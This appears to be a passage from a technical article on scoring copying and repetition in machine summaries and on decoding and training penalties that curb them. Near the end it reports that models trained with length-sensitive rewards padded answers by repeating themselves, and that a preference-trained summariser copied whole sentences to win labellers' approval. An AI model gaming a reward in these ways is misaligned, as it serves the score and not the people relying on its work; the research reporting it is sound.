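| Opening sentence, copied | 1.00 | 14.0 | 0.00 | whole sentence | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Synonym swap: "ageing" for "old" | 0.93 | 6.9 | 0.15 | none | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Two copied sentences in article order | 1.00 | 12.3 | 0.04 | whole sentences | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Reordering: the same two, reversed | 1.00 | 12.3 | 0.04 | whole sentences | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| One long quotation among new words | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.53 | whole sentence, then none | 0.54 | 4.23 |
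| Scattered shared words | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.00 | none | 0.95 | 29.04 |

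## Checking the scores: settings, baselines and human judgement

The formulas for density and redundancy don't specify how to split the text into tokens, whether "The" and "the" match, or whether to keep punctuation, so whoever writes the script has to choose. The table shows how these choices affect the scores for two of the earlier examples. Coverage and density are for the mixed bridge summary ("The council voted to close the old bridge after engineers found cracks."), and redundancy is for the repetitive one.

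| Setting | Coverage | Density | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case, no punctuation | 0.92 | 2.92 | 9.6 |
| Capitals kept | 0.83 | 2.67 | 9.6 |
| Punctuation marks count as tokens | 0.92 | 2.77 | 10.9 |
| Text split only at spaces | 0.83 | 2.83 | 9.6 |
| Common words removed | 1.00 | 2.25 | 4.0 |
| Every word split into two tokens | 0.92 | 5.83 | 19.2 |
| Only fragments of three or more tokens | 0.42 | 2.08 | 9.6 |

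If capitals are kept, "engineers" no longer matches, because the article has the word only at the start of a sentence. A difference in capitals affects the score more when it falls in a long run of matching words. "The bridge will shut for repairs. From Monday, the bridge will shut for repairs" has a redundancy of 10.3 in lower case and 7.1 with capitals kept. Fan and colleagues lower-cased their New York Times data except for names, which they found with software. If the software recognises a name in one sentence but misses it in the next, the two copies don't match.

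If the script splits text only at spaces, punctuation stays attached to the words, and the summary's "cracks." doesn't match the article's "cracks". Counting punctuation marks as separate tokens avoids this, but it can bring short phrases up to the three-token minimum for redundancy. For example, "He said" followed by a full stop, used twice in a 30-token summary, adds 1.2 to the score, but it would add nothing if punctuation weren't counted.

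Splitting words into smaller tokens changes the scores most. If every word becomes k tokens, the fragments and the output all become k times as long, so density and redundancy are both multiplied by k. Language models' tokenisers inflate the scores unevenly because they split rare words into several pieces and leave common ones whole. A single unusual surname, for example, could be a three-token fragment.

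The same text can get different repetition scores in different scripts. Japanese can be written either in the usual mix of scripts or entirely in kana, characters that stand for syllables. *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models* (2025) scored the same ten novels both ways. Rep-2, the share of repeated bigrams, was 0.60 in normal script and 0.78 in kana. The kana score was higher because kana has a vocabulary about ten times smaller, so more bigrams repeat.

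No setting suits every purpose. *Mitigating the Impact of Reference Quality on Evaluation of Summarization Systems* (2024) compared four ways of splitting text for a score based on weighted n-grams, checked each against human ratings, and chose 3-grams of very small tokens from a vocabulary of only 100. Yao and colleagues got good results with n = 1 when looking for loops in language models' output. A loop uses few different words, so counting single words is enough to detect it, whereas in a 50-word summary a count of single words mostly picks up "the" and "of".

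### Names and stock phrases

Some copying and repetition is unavoidable. Suppose the bridge article had named the "Ashford and District Joint Highways Authority" instead of the town council, and a summary read "A damaged bridge will shut for half a year, the Ashford and District Joint Highways Authority decided." Everything except the name is reworded, but the density is (49 + 3) ÷ 17 = 3.06, higher than that of the mixed summary, which copies real phrases. Treating the name as one token lowers the density to 0.58. Each name needs its own token, because a shared placeholder would make different names match, just as Fan and colleagues' zeros make different numbers match.

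Stock phrases from websites have a similar effect. One CNN/Daily Mail reference ends with "click here for the latest manchester united news". If both the reworded bridge summary and the article page ended with that line, the summary's density would rise from 0.20 to 2.91. If data preparation had removed the line from the article but not from the summary, most of it would count as new wording. Fan and colleagues stripped leftovers such as "photo" and "graph" from the ends of their New York Times summaries before scoring them.

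### Output length

Because density has no fixed ceiling, a system that writes more can score higher without copying a larger share. Dividing by length once more caps the score at 1, but like Bommasani and Cardie's formula with p = 2, it penalizes outputs that copy several separate sentences, and the penalty grows with the number of sentences:

| Output | Density | Density ÷ length |
|---|---|---|
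| One copied passage of 40 words | 40 | 1.00 |
| One copied passage of 400 words | 400 | 1.00 |
| 2 copied sentences of 20 words, from different places | 20 | 0.50 |
| 20 copied sentences of 20 words, from different places | 20 | 0.05 |

All four outputs are copied in full, yet the last one scores only 0.05.

In *PeerSum*, Li, Qi and Lau (2022) study a dataset of peer reviews of scientific papers, in which the summary is the meta-review that a senior reviewer writes. The meta-reviews had lower coverage than the summaries in three other datasets, but longer copied fragments. Li and colleagues point out that density measures the raw length of the fragments, not their length relative to the summary, so high density doesn't mean that the meta-reviews are mostly copied. They suggest that reviewers' long technical terms may account for some of the fragments.

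Dividing by text length a second time works better for redundancy. A stock phrase that recurs every 500 words then adds 0.000036 to the score of both a 1,000-word text and a 100,000-word one, whereas before it counted a hundred times as much in the longer text. The drawback is that a sentence written twice in a long answer barely affects the score.

It is safest to compare outputs of the same length, either by asking every system for the same number of words or by comparing only outputs in the same length band. When that isn't possible, cutting the longer output at a sentence end is better than comparing the raw scores. Very short outputs need separate treatment because they have no room to repeat a phrase. A text needs at least six tokens to contain a three-token phrase twice without overlap. *RangeSWA* (2026), a paper on getting diffusion language models to write longer text, gives every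 text of under four words a 4-gram repetition of zero.

### How much of the source to count

Language models have a limit on input length, so researchers often cut long sources, and the scores then depend on where they cut. If the bridge article were cut after its second sentence, the copied summary's coverage would drop from 1 to 0.75 and its density from 12.33 to 8.33, because its sentence about the cost would no longer match anything in the source.

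Dreyer and colleagues measured how shortening the source affects MINT scores on Multi-News. The same human references scored 72.8% against 800 words of source and 78.2% against 500. They seemed to contain more rewording only because the matching text was gone. BART's score rose more, from 37.1% to 45.9%, but Dreyer and colleagues trained a separate model for each length, so the models themselves may also have behaved differently.

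Adding source text has the opposite effect, as it did when researchers added related articles to the Wikipedia news summaries. Li and colleagues scored the same meta-reviews first against the official reviews alone, then with public comments and authors' responses added. The share of new words fell from 35.3% to 28.7%. The share of new 3-grams hardly changed, from 90.9% to 90.3%, since added text seldom contains the same three words in a row as the meta-review.

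Scoring a system against the text it actually received is reasonable, because it can't have copied anything else. But then the references need to be scored against the same text, or the comparison will be off by several points.

### Baselines

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Three are easy to add: the human references, the first few sentences of the source, and the output of a simple system that extracts sentences. Fan and colleagues' models, for example, did well on redundancy compared with the plain sequence-to-sequence model but very badly compared with the human references.

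The human baseline depends on the kind of text. *Code Copycat Conundrum* (2025) measured repetition in programs that language models wrote for standard benchmarks. The human solutions repeated almost no 3-grams or whole lines, while most models repeated both. In the Japanese novels, more than half of all bigrams were repeats.

Scoring the source's opening sentences helps check both the script and the system. These sentences are one unbroken copy, so their coverage should be 1 and their density should equal their length. The table shows figures from Fabbri and colleagues' SummEval data for CNN/Daily Mail, with experts' average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. Consistency means that the summary contains only what the source supports, and relevance means that it focuses on what is important.

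| Summaries | Words | Coverage | Density | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences | 87 | 0.98 | 57.8 | 4.98 | 4.14 |
| RNES (extracts sentences) | 100 | 0.99 | 67.7 | 4.97 | 4.06 |
| Pointer-generator | 64 | 1.00 | 26.1 | 4.65 | 3.55 |
| Bottom-Up | 57 | 0.98 | 12.6 | 4.25 | 3.38 |
| Kryściński and colleagues' model | 76 | 0.97 | 9.0 | 3.27 | 3.15 |
| T5 | 60 | 0.98 | 13.0 | 4.93 | 4.23 |
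| BART | 62 | 0.98 | 15.3 | 4.94 | 4.25 |

The first row fails the check because its density is 57.8 when it should be about 87. Its coverage of 0.98 means that one or two tokens per summary didn't match, probably because the summary and article were prepared differently. A single break at a random point in a copied run reduces its density to two thirds on average, which here would be 58, so this small mismatch seems to have removed a third of the score.

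Coverage is close to 1 for every system, so it can hardly tell them apart on this dataset.

The references are a good guide to how much people copy and repeat, but not always to quality. Experts gave the CNN/Daily Mail references 4.47 for consistency and 3.77 for relevance, and BART scored higher on both. Many of the references contained links to other articles, like the Manchester United line, which the experts treated as made-up content.

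### Do readers notice the repetition that the scores count?

Fan and colleagues published their redundancy score with only one small human test. Two judges read 60 New York Times articles and ranked three summaries of each: the reference, one from the plain sequence-to-sequence model, and one from Fan and colleagues' model. The average ranks for non-redundancy, where lower is better, were 1.4 for the references, 1.6 for their model and 2.0 for sequence-to-sequence. The redundancy scores put the three in the same order.

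This is weak support, because three systems can be ordered in only six ways, so the score and the judges had a one in six chance of agreeing by luck. The ranks also suggest that the judges often saw no difference in redundancy. The three average ranks for non-redundancy add up to 5.0, but without ties they would add up to 6, as they do for fluency and informativeness. Repetition was much rarer on the New York Times data than on CNN/Daily Mail, so a test on CNN/Daily Mail would have been more informative. The paper doesn't compare the score with the judges' rankings for individual summaries.

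Zhou, Wei and Zhou (2020), in *At Which Level Should We Extract?*, asked people whether summaries of 50 CNN/Daily Mail articles contained redundant information. They compared three kinds of extracted summary. An oracle made the first by picking the sentences that overlap most with the reference summary. Two systems built on the language model BERT made the others without the reference, one picking whole sentences and the other picking clauses.

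| Summaries | Words | rep-2 | rep-3 | People found redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 58 | 1.40% | 0.21% | not tested |
| Oracle sentences | 70 | 2.22% | 0.51% | 12% |
| Clauses chosen by BERT | 69 | 6.00% | 2.85% | 29% |
| Sentences chosen by BERT | 83 | 7.68% | 4.13% | 49% |

The repetition counts and the human readers give the same ranking. Length may explain part of the last step in that ranking, but not the gap between the oracle and the clauses, which are almost equally long. Even when only about 4% of 3-grams were repeats, people found redundancy in about half of the summaries, though they may also have noticed reworded repetition, which the counts miss.

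The largest comparison is SummEval, in which three experts rated 17 sets of outputs on 100 articles. The table gives Kendall's tau between each count's ranking of the systems and the experts' ranking.

| Count | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | −0.13 | 0.35 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| Density | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Novel bigrams | 0.03 | −0.54 | −0.35 | −0.10 |
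| Repeated words | −0.38 | 0.10 | −0.07 | −0.37 |
| Repeated bigrams | −0.38 | −0.01 | −0.24 | −0.46 |
| Repeated 3-grams | −0.22 | 0.15 | −0.02 | −0.26 |
| Length | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

With 17 sets of outputs, unrelated rankings would give a tau between about −0.35 and 0.35 in 95% of cases, so most of these values could be due to chance. The correlation between repeated bigrams and relevance is probably real. In 99 of the 136 pairs, the system that repeated more bigrams got the lower relevance rating, which makes sense because raters were told to penalize redundancy under relevance. Repeated 3-grams did worse than repeated bigrams on every dimension where repetition should lower a summary's rating.

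One of the paper's examples suggests a reason. A summary about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace says that he "dropped his rifle on the side of the box and dropping his rifle" and that the incident was "caught on camera camera camera". The experts gave it 1.7 out of 5 for fluency. But no run of three tokens occurs twice in it, so its rep-3 score is 0, and so is its score on Fan and colleagues' redundancy measure. Counting bigrams does detect the repetition, since "his rifle", "manhole cover" and "camera camera" recur.

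Who does the rating also matters. Crowd workers gave the same summary 2.8 for fluency, only slightly less than the 3.4 they gave to one that the experts considered perfect. Across the whole dataset, the crowd workers' ratings had almost no correlation with the experts'. The experts' agreement with each other was also low at first, at 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they could see each other's scores and reconsider large differences, so part of the final agreement came from discussion.

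There is less evidence for current language models. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a study of whether models use the right pronouns for people, measured the repetition rate of model outputs as a side check. The Llama 3.1 models repeated themselves noticeably more than Mixtral and OLMo 2, and human evaluators saw this too. This is one case where the rate and human judgement agreed on which model family repeats most, and it doesn't show that the rate can rank individual answers.

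### Do readers mind copying?

Readers mostly liked copied text in the ratings that Grusky and colleagues collected. Crowd workers rated summaries of 60 Newsroom articles for informativeness, relevance, fluency and coherence, with three workers per summary. The first three sentences of the article got the highest average, 4.08. TextRank, which only extracts sentences, came next with 3.81, ahead of the three pointer-generators (3.46 to 3.73) and a sequence-to-sequence model that couldn't copy (2.40). TextRank won mainly on fluency and coherence, while the best pointer-generator beat it on informativeness and relevance.

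By contrast, the baseline that returns only the copied fragments of the reference averaged 3.08, although its ROUGE scores are far higher than any real system's. Its output is often not a sentence. For the reworded bridge summary, it would return "bridge will for". Crowd workers' ratings like these are less reliable than experts', but experts seem unlikely to prefer such output.

In SummEval, density correlates with the experts' consistency ratings more closely than any other count in the table. Its tau of 0.65 means that density and the experts ordered 112 of the 136 pairs of systems the same way. Fabbri and colleagues suggest this is because most systems of the time reworded little, so a score that rewards long matches with the source also rewards accuracy.

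### Copying as a stand-in for quality

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, examined what happens when systems reword well. They call a feature spurious if it correlates with quality in one set of examples but not in another, carefully chosen set. Their main example is density as a measure of faithfulness. A copied summary is usually faithful, but density can't distinguish a faithful summary from an unfaithful one that copies just as much.

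They compared density with two trained models, FactCC and DAE, that judge whether a source supports a summary. The table's first column gives the share of system pairs that each method ranked in the same order as the human raters did. The second gives the same share for only those systems that the raters considered faithful (above 4.5 out of 5) and that copied relatively little (density below 30).

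| Method | All pairs of systems | Faithful systems that reword |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 56.5% | 26.6% |
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| Model trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Across all systems, a simple count of copied words did as well as models trained for the job. Within the second group, every method except the last did worse than chance. The SummEval ratings show how this can happen. BART has a much lower density than the pointer-generator (15.3 against 26.1) but a higher consistency rating (4.94 against 4.65). T5 and Bottom-Up have almost the same density (13.0 and 12.6), but T5 was rated 4.93 for consistency and Bottom-Up 4.25.

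The trained models probably failed because they had learned to detect copying. DAE's scores for individual summaries had a correlation of 0.76 with density but only 0.38 with the human ratings. For FactCC, the figures were 0.59 and 0.36. Durmus and colleagues then trained a model to predict both whether a summary is faithful and how dense it is. They adjusted the shared part of the network so that the density prediction would fail, which forces the faithfulness prediction to rely on something else. The correlation with density dropped to 0.28, and the model was the only one to beat chance in the harder group, though it judged only 59.2% of pairs correctly.

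Length plays the same role in conversation. On the PersonaChat dialogues, a trained score called USL-H correlated about as strongly with the length of a reply (0.51) as with human ratings of its quality (0.50). On another set of dialogues, TopicalChat, combining length with perplexity predicted the ratings better than any of the trained scores did. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and lower values usually indicate more fluent text.

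Repetition can distort perplexity because a loop is very easy to predict. *RangeSWA* therefore reports perplexity alongside 4-gram repetition and the entropy of the words used. For one of the models, its tables strike out results with an entropy below 5, so that text repeating a few words can't count as the best result.

More recent work on summaries again finds simple features among those most closely associated with human ratings. Sadeghi, Milios and Rudzicz (2025), in *Exploring the features used for summary evaluation by Human and GPT*, looked for features of the SummEval summaries that correlate with high ratings. For relevance, the strongest was how predictable the summary is given its source, followed by entropy, perplexity and several others, including the numbers of words, syllables and difficult words. Most of these rise with length. Entropy and perplexity, which they calculated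 from word frequencies, also fall when a summary repeats itself, so it isn't clear whether raters were rewarding longer summaries or less repetitive ones. Ratings by GPT models correlated with largely the same features, so replacing human raters with a language model wouldn't remove the problem.

All of this evidence about summaries comes from systems built before 2021, and automatic scores often agree less with readers when the outputs are good. For this reason, *References Matter* (2025) collected new ratings from three master's students in computational linguistics. They judged summaries of 48 documents, with four summaries by language models and five by people for each document. The models' summaries usually got higher ratings than the human ones. Among the models, GPT-4o got the highest rating for consistency, the quality that density predicted best in SummEval, but the lowest for coherence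 and relevance. The students also picked its summaries as the best less often than any other model's.

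## Using the scores as penalties

A score that detects repetition or copying can also help prevent it. Language models write one token at a time. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The program running the model then picks a token and adds it to the text. It can always take the most probable token (greedy search) or draw one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), as chatbots usually do.

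Summarisers from around 2018 mostly used beam search, which *Neural Abstractive Text Summarization with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2018) describes as a compromise between greedy search and an exact search for the best sequence. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each with possible next tokens, and keeps the most probable results. Suppose that after "The bridge will" a model gives "close" a probability of 0.6 and "shut" 0.4. If the best continuation of "close" has a probability of 0.3 and the best continuation of "shut" has 0.9, greedy search chooses "close" and gets a sequence with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. A beam search that keeps two candidates finds the sequence with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

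A program can use a fragment score when it compares candidate texts or picks the next token. Developers can also include the score earlier, in the reward used to train the model.

### Ranking candidate texts

Fan and colleagues used beam search with 12 candidates and changed how the program ranks them. Every ten steps, it computes:

score = log p + 0.4 × r + 0.1 × s

r = log(1 − #LRS × |LRS| ÷ length)

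Here p is the candidate's probability, and s is the share of the words in the model's list of who did what to whom that the candidate has already used. LRS is the longest repeating substring, the longest run of at least three tokens that occurs more than once, so the fraction in r is the share of the text that this repeat takes up.

In the repetitive bridge summary, the repeat takes up 12 of 15 words, so r = log 0.2 = −1.61. Multiplied by 0.4, that has the same effect as multiplying the candidate's probability by 0.53. The table gives the effect for other shares:

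| Share of the text in the longest repeat | r | Effect on the candidate's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −0.22 | × 0.91 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | × 0.76 |
| 0.80 | −1.61 | × 0.53 |
| 0.95 | −3.00 | × 0.30 |
| 1.00 | −∞ | × 0 |

The penalty is mild over most of this range. A candidate with 80% of its length taken up by one repeated sentence loses about as much as it would if one of its words were half as likely. When the repeat fills the whole text, the formula takes the logarithm of 0, which is minus infinity, so the candidate can never win. This happens with Fan and colleagues' example of bad repetition, the Senate sentence written twice, if only words count. If the semicolon and the full stop also count as tokens, the length is 14 and the penalty only multiplies the candidate's probability by 0.46.

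Loops cause another problem. If a text is the word "bridge" written six times, the longest run that occurs twice has five words, counting overlapping occurrences. The share is then 10 ÷ 6, so the formula takes the logarithm of a negative number, which is undefined. If every candidate is a loop, the formula can't rank them. Capping the share at a value such as 0.99 would fix both problems.

A reranker can only choose among the candidates it has, and beam search candidates often differ only in the last token. Fan and colleagues therefore let each candidate contribute at most six extensions per step. They fill six of the 12 places by probability and the other six with texts that differ strongly from those already chosen. Between rerankings, a weaker check with a weight of 0.1 favours candidates with a higher share of unique content words.

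*Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) reranks once, after the model has written several versions of each summary sentence. It compares every combination of versions, 625 for four sentences with five versions each, and ranks those with the fewest repeated n-grams highest. The gain was small because each sentence came from a different part of the article, so there was little repetition to remove.

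### Banning repeated phrases

A simpler method is to ban repeated 3-grams. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) introduced a beam search rule that sets a token's probability to 0 if it would complete a 3-gram the candidate already contains. The paper justified the rule by noting that human summaries in the CNN/Daily Mail and New York Times data almost never contain the same 3-gram twice. *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reports that over 99% of 3-grams in human summaries are unique, and that the best summarisers of the time all relied on this ban.

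In the bridge summary, the ban takes effect after "Drivers face delays. The bridge". The model can't continue with "will", because "the bridge will" has already occurred, so it has to use its next choice. The same rule would stop a summary from naming Our Lady Queen of Angels twice. But it would allow "camera camera camera", since that 3-gram occurs only once.

*Bottom-Up Abstractive Summarization* (Gehrmann, Deng and Rush, 2018) combined the ban with a penalty based on attention. For each source token, the program adds up the attention it has received while the model wrote the summary. Any amount above 1 counts against the candidate, because copying the same words twice means attending to them twice. (The printed formula adds this amount to the candidate's score, which would reward repetition; it has to be subtracted.) The penalty raised the ROUGE-1 of their pointer-generator from 36.25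 to 39.12 with no change to training. The coverage mechanism of See and colleagues, which the model has to learn, reached 39.53.

### DRY

Interfaces to current models usually offer softer controls. A presence penalty lowers the logit of every token that has already appeared by a fixed amount, a frequency penalty lowers it further with each occurrence, and a repetition penalty scales it down. None of them depends on the order of the tokens, so they penalize a repeated line break as much as the start of a loop.

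*One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports that these controls failed for a model that writes single bytes, of which there are only 256, instead of choosing from some 150,000 tokens. All the common bytes appear within a few steps, so the penalties lower all their scores together and leave their ranking almost unchanged. Banning repeated byte sequences would have wrongly interfered at 41% of the steps in normal text. The developers use loop detection only to stop a runaway output.

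Weidmann and colleagues evaluate a method called DRY, for "don't repeat yourself", that does consider order. At each step the program looks for earlier places in the text that match its current ending. If a token followed such a place before, writing it again would extend the match, and the program lowers its logit:

new logit = logit − λβ^(n−L)

Here n is the length of the longest match the token would extend, and L is the length at which the penalty starts. Tokens that wouldn't extend a match of at least L tokens are unaffected. The main tests used λ = 0.8, β = 1.75 and L = 2. The table shows what this does to a token that the model would otherwise choose with a probability of 50% or 99%, if no other token gets a penalty:

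| Match length n | Amount subtracted | Probability, from 50% | Probability, from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 31% | 98% |
| 3 | 1.40 | 20% | 96% |
| 4 | 2.45 | 8% | 90% |
| 5 | 4.29 | 1% | 58% |
| 6 | 7.50 | 0.06% | 5% |

A model that gives its next word a probability close to 1 can therefore repeat a phrase of five or six tokens, but rarely a longer one. In the bridge summary, the penalty is zero for the second "The bridge", 0.80 for "will" and 4.29 for "repairs".

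To measure loops, Weidmann and colleagues use the suffix-extension rate. This is the share of steps at which the new token extends a match of at least a given length, here four or eight tokens. They ran three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on nine kinds of prompt, with up to 256 tokens per output:

| Control | Rate, 4 or more tokens | Rate, 8 or more tokens | distinct-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
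| None | 0.124 | 0.069 | 0.958 |
| Placebo | 0.121 | 0.069 | 0.957 |
| Presence penalty | 0.112 | 0.064 | 0.959 |
| Frequency penalty | 0.097 | 0.056 | 0.967 |
| Repetition penalty | 0.083 | 0.047 | 0.969 |
| DRY | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.975 |
| Ban on repeated n-grams | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.986 |

The placebo intervened as often as DRY but on randomly chosen tokens. It had almost no effect, so disturbing the model at random doesn't break loops. Some improvement from DRY was guaranteed, though, because it penalizes the same event that the rate counts. The human comparison is better evidence. Raters compared 600 pairs of outputs, and some of these pairs set an output with DRY against an uncontrolled one. In those pairs, raters preferred DRY for avoiding loops 48% of the time and the uncontrolled output 7% of the time, and saw no difference in the rest.

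The paper's settings list a ban on repeated 4-grams, but the table's figures don't fit this, since such a ban would make the first rate 0 and distinct-4 exactly 1. The ban in the table was probably on longer n-grams.

The ban has the lowest loop rate but does the most damage elsewhere. Weidmann and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MT-Bench (conversations graded out of 10), MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8k (school maths problems):

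| Control | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.95 | 79.2% | 92.1% |
| DRY | 8.97 | 79.1% | 92.0% |
| Repetition penalty | 8.61 | 76.8% | 88.4% |
| Ban on repeated n-grams | 8.12 | 71.4% | 81.2% |

A maths solution often has to restate a quantity or reuse an expression from an earlier line, which would explain why the ban lowered the GSM8k score by almost 11 points.

DRY protects some legitimate repeats with sequence breakers, which are tokens such as line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. It never penalizes a breaker, and a match can't extend across one, so matching starts over at each new speaker label or table row. In a test on formatted text, DRY penalized a token that the format required at 28.4% of steps without breakers and 1.2% with them.

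Breakers don't protect a long refrain. By the seventh token of a repeated line, the match is six tokens long, and even a near-certain word drops to a probability of about 5%. On prompts that call for refrains, names and repeated labels, DRY cut the suffix-extension rate by about half, which Weidmann and colleagues present as moderate compared with the ban. But the rate counts correct refrains as well as loops, so part of the reduction may be the loss of repetition that the prompts called for.

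DRY also misses loops that change slightly. In the constellation list, the line break resets the match at every entry and the number differs each time, so "Volans" would get at most a mild penalty. Weidmann and colleagues acknowledge that the method applies only to verbatim repetition. It is still useful, since such loops occur even in large commercial models. *LZ Penalty* (2025) documents Gemini 2.5 Pro repeating the same text over and over in the code editor Cursor, though it calls such cases uncommon.

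### Penalising long copies

For copying, Dreyer and colleagues turn the idea behind density into a rule for beam search. Each copied fragment f multiplies the candidate's probability by

λ_h = 2^(−|f|² ÷ h²)

where h is the fragment length at which the multiplier is one half. With h = 4, a 4-word copy gives 0.5. One 8-word copy gives 2^(−64 ÷ 16) = 0.06, while two separate 4-word copies give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The exponents add up to Σ|f|² ÷ h², and Σ|f|² is also the top half of the density formula. For the copied bridge summary, with fragments of 14 and 10 words, the combined multiplier is 2^(−18.5), or about 1 in 370,000.

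The program applies the rule as the fragment grows. When a new word extends a copied run to length k, the program divides out the previous multiplier and applies the new one, so the extra factor is 2^(−(2k−1) ÷ h²). With h = 4, this factor is 0.96 for the first copied word, 0.74 for the fourth, 0.52 for the eighth and 0.31 for the fourteenth. Copying a name therefore incurs only a small penalty, but the penalty for each additional word grows as the program continues to copy a sentence.

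The rule doesn't require retraining, and one number, h, controls its strength. On CNN/Daily Mail, the average MINT score of BART's summaries rose from 0.176 without the rule to 0.435 with h = 4 and 0.708 with h = 2, but factual accuracy fell. Using 1 ÷ λ_h instead of λ_h rewards long copies.

Weber, Shekhar and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling Decoding for More Abstractive Summaries with Copy-Based Networks*, had earlier tried a penalty without any squaring. It uses the pointer-generator's generation probability, which is low when the model mostly copies. A candidate loses points if its average generation probability is below a target m*:

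penalty at step t = 0.5 × t × (m* − average generation probability)

With their target of 0.4, a word that the model copies outright adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the penalty. A word that it generates outright takes off 0.3, as long as the total stays above 0. The position of the word doesn't matter, so the penalty is linear in the number of copied words. The table compares the two rules for a text that so far consists of eight copied words:

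| Copied so far | Dreyer and colleagues, h = 4 | Weber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 8 words | × 0.06 | × 0.20 |
| Two runs of 4 words | × 0.25 | × 0.20 |
| Eight single words | × 0.71 | × 0.20 |

The linear penalty still broke up long copies. For the pointer-generator with coverage, the share of summary 25-grams that came from the article fell from 28.72% to 3.93%, and ROUGE-1 fell from 38.82 to 36.22. In a smaller test, the average generation probability had risen only from 0.24 to 0.29. Weber and colleagues suggest that an occasional generated word interrupts the copying and lets the model's attention jump to another part of the article.

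One of their sample summaries shows how a less extractive summary can get a fact wrong. The article says that photos of detainee abuse, which a judge had ordered the US government to release, won't be public right away. The standard summary copies its sentences from the article. The controlled one is shorter and copies less, but it says the photos "may have been made public right away".

Gehrmann and colleagues restricted which source words their model could copy, after finding that more than half of their baseline's copied tokens were in runs of over 10 tokens, compared with 10% in human summaries. A separate network marks the source words likely to belong in a summary, and the model can copy only those, though it can still generate the others from its vocabulary. The restriction breaks up long copied runs because most sentences contain some unmarked words, and it raised ROUGE-1 to 41.22.

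### Rewards during training

In reinforcement learning, the model writes outputs, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This changes the model itself, unlike a rule applied during generation.

Kryściński and colleagues rewarded a summariser for new wording. Their reward was 0.9 × ROUGE-L plus 0.1 × the share of novel 3-grams, adjusted for length. Their system also used a separate language model to help with phrasing. On CNN/Daily Mail, 30% of its 3-grams were novel, compared with 6% for the pointer-generator with coverage and 70% for the human references. Its ROUGE-1 was 40.19, slightly higher than the pointer-generator's 39.53.

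Five people rated 100 summaries from 1 to 10, and the new system scored 6.35 for readability, compared with 6.76 for the pointer-generator. Relevance was about the same. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, describe the system as worse than the state of the art on both ROUGE and human ratings, citing the pointer-generator as an example. That is right for readability, but the new system beat the pointer-generator on all three versions of ROUGE that Kryściński and colleagues report.

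Rewards can also increase copying by accident. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Paid labellers picked the best of four summaries, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward. After 60,000 comparisons, the summariser copied whole sentences 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail and 71% of the time on Reddit.

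Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy, but not copying. The models repeated very little, and copying was the easiest way to be accurate. The researchers also suspect that some labellers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. The labellers preferred the model's summaries to the human references for 84% of the news articles and 96% of the Reddit posts, but they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summaries.

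The model copied selectively. On Reddit, its summaries began with the first three words of the post 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "so". Copying also depended on the model's starting point. A version trained first on human summaries and then on the labellers' choices copied whole sentences only 30% of the time on news and 6% on Reddit.

More recent work mostly uses repetition penalties to stop models from padding their reasoning. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained models on maths problems with a reward that favours short correct answers over long ones. It also penalises wrong answers less when they are long, to encourage the model to keep thinking when it is stuck. With enough training, the model began to lengthen its answers to hard questions by repeating itself. It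 also used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests it was trying fewer approaches.

A penalty on repeated n-grams led to shorter answers and better results. It worked best when applied to the repeated tokens rather than as one deduction for the whole answer, presumably because this shows the model more clearly what to avoid. *DeLoop* (2026) found the same with software agents that get stuck repeating an action. Penalising each looping action reduced the share of looping runs to 15.0%, compared with 47.3% when the agent received a single reward at the end of each run.

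The formulas vary in severity. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), which trains a model to detect forged images and text, subtracts rep-3, so the Senate sentence written twice would lose 0.40. *HAPO* (2025), which trains models to reason briefly, subtracts the share of tokens that lie in any repeated 3-gram. Every word of the Senate example lies in one, so it would lose 1.0, as much as a correct answer earns. The *HAPO* penalty made answers shorter but lowered accuracy by about 5%, 8% and 9% on three sets of maths problems. The paper suggests that the penalty was too strong and that longer n-grams might work better. That seems likely, since ordinary maths reuses many short expressions.

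Length rewards don't always lead to repetition. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) rewarded a model for format and length without checking its answers, and tracked the longest repeated substring as a share of the output. Repetition was high at first, mainly because the model wrote several copies of the command that marks a final answer. Repetition fell sharply within 15 training steps and stayed low.

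### Satisfying a penalty without improving

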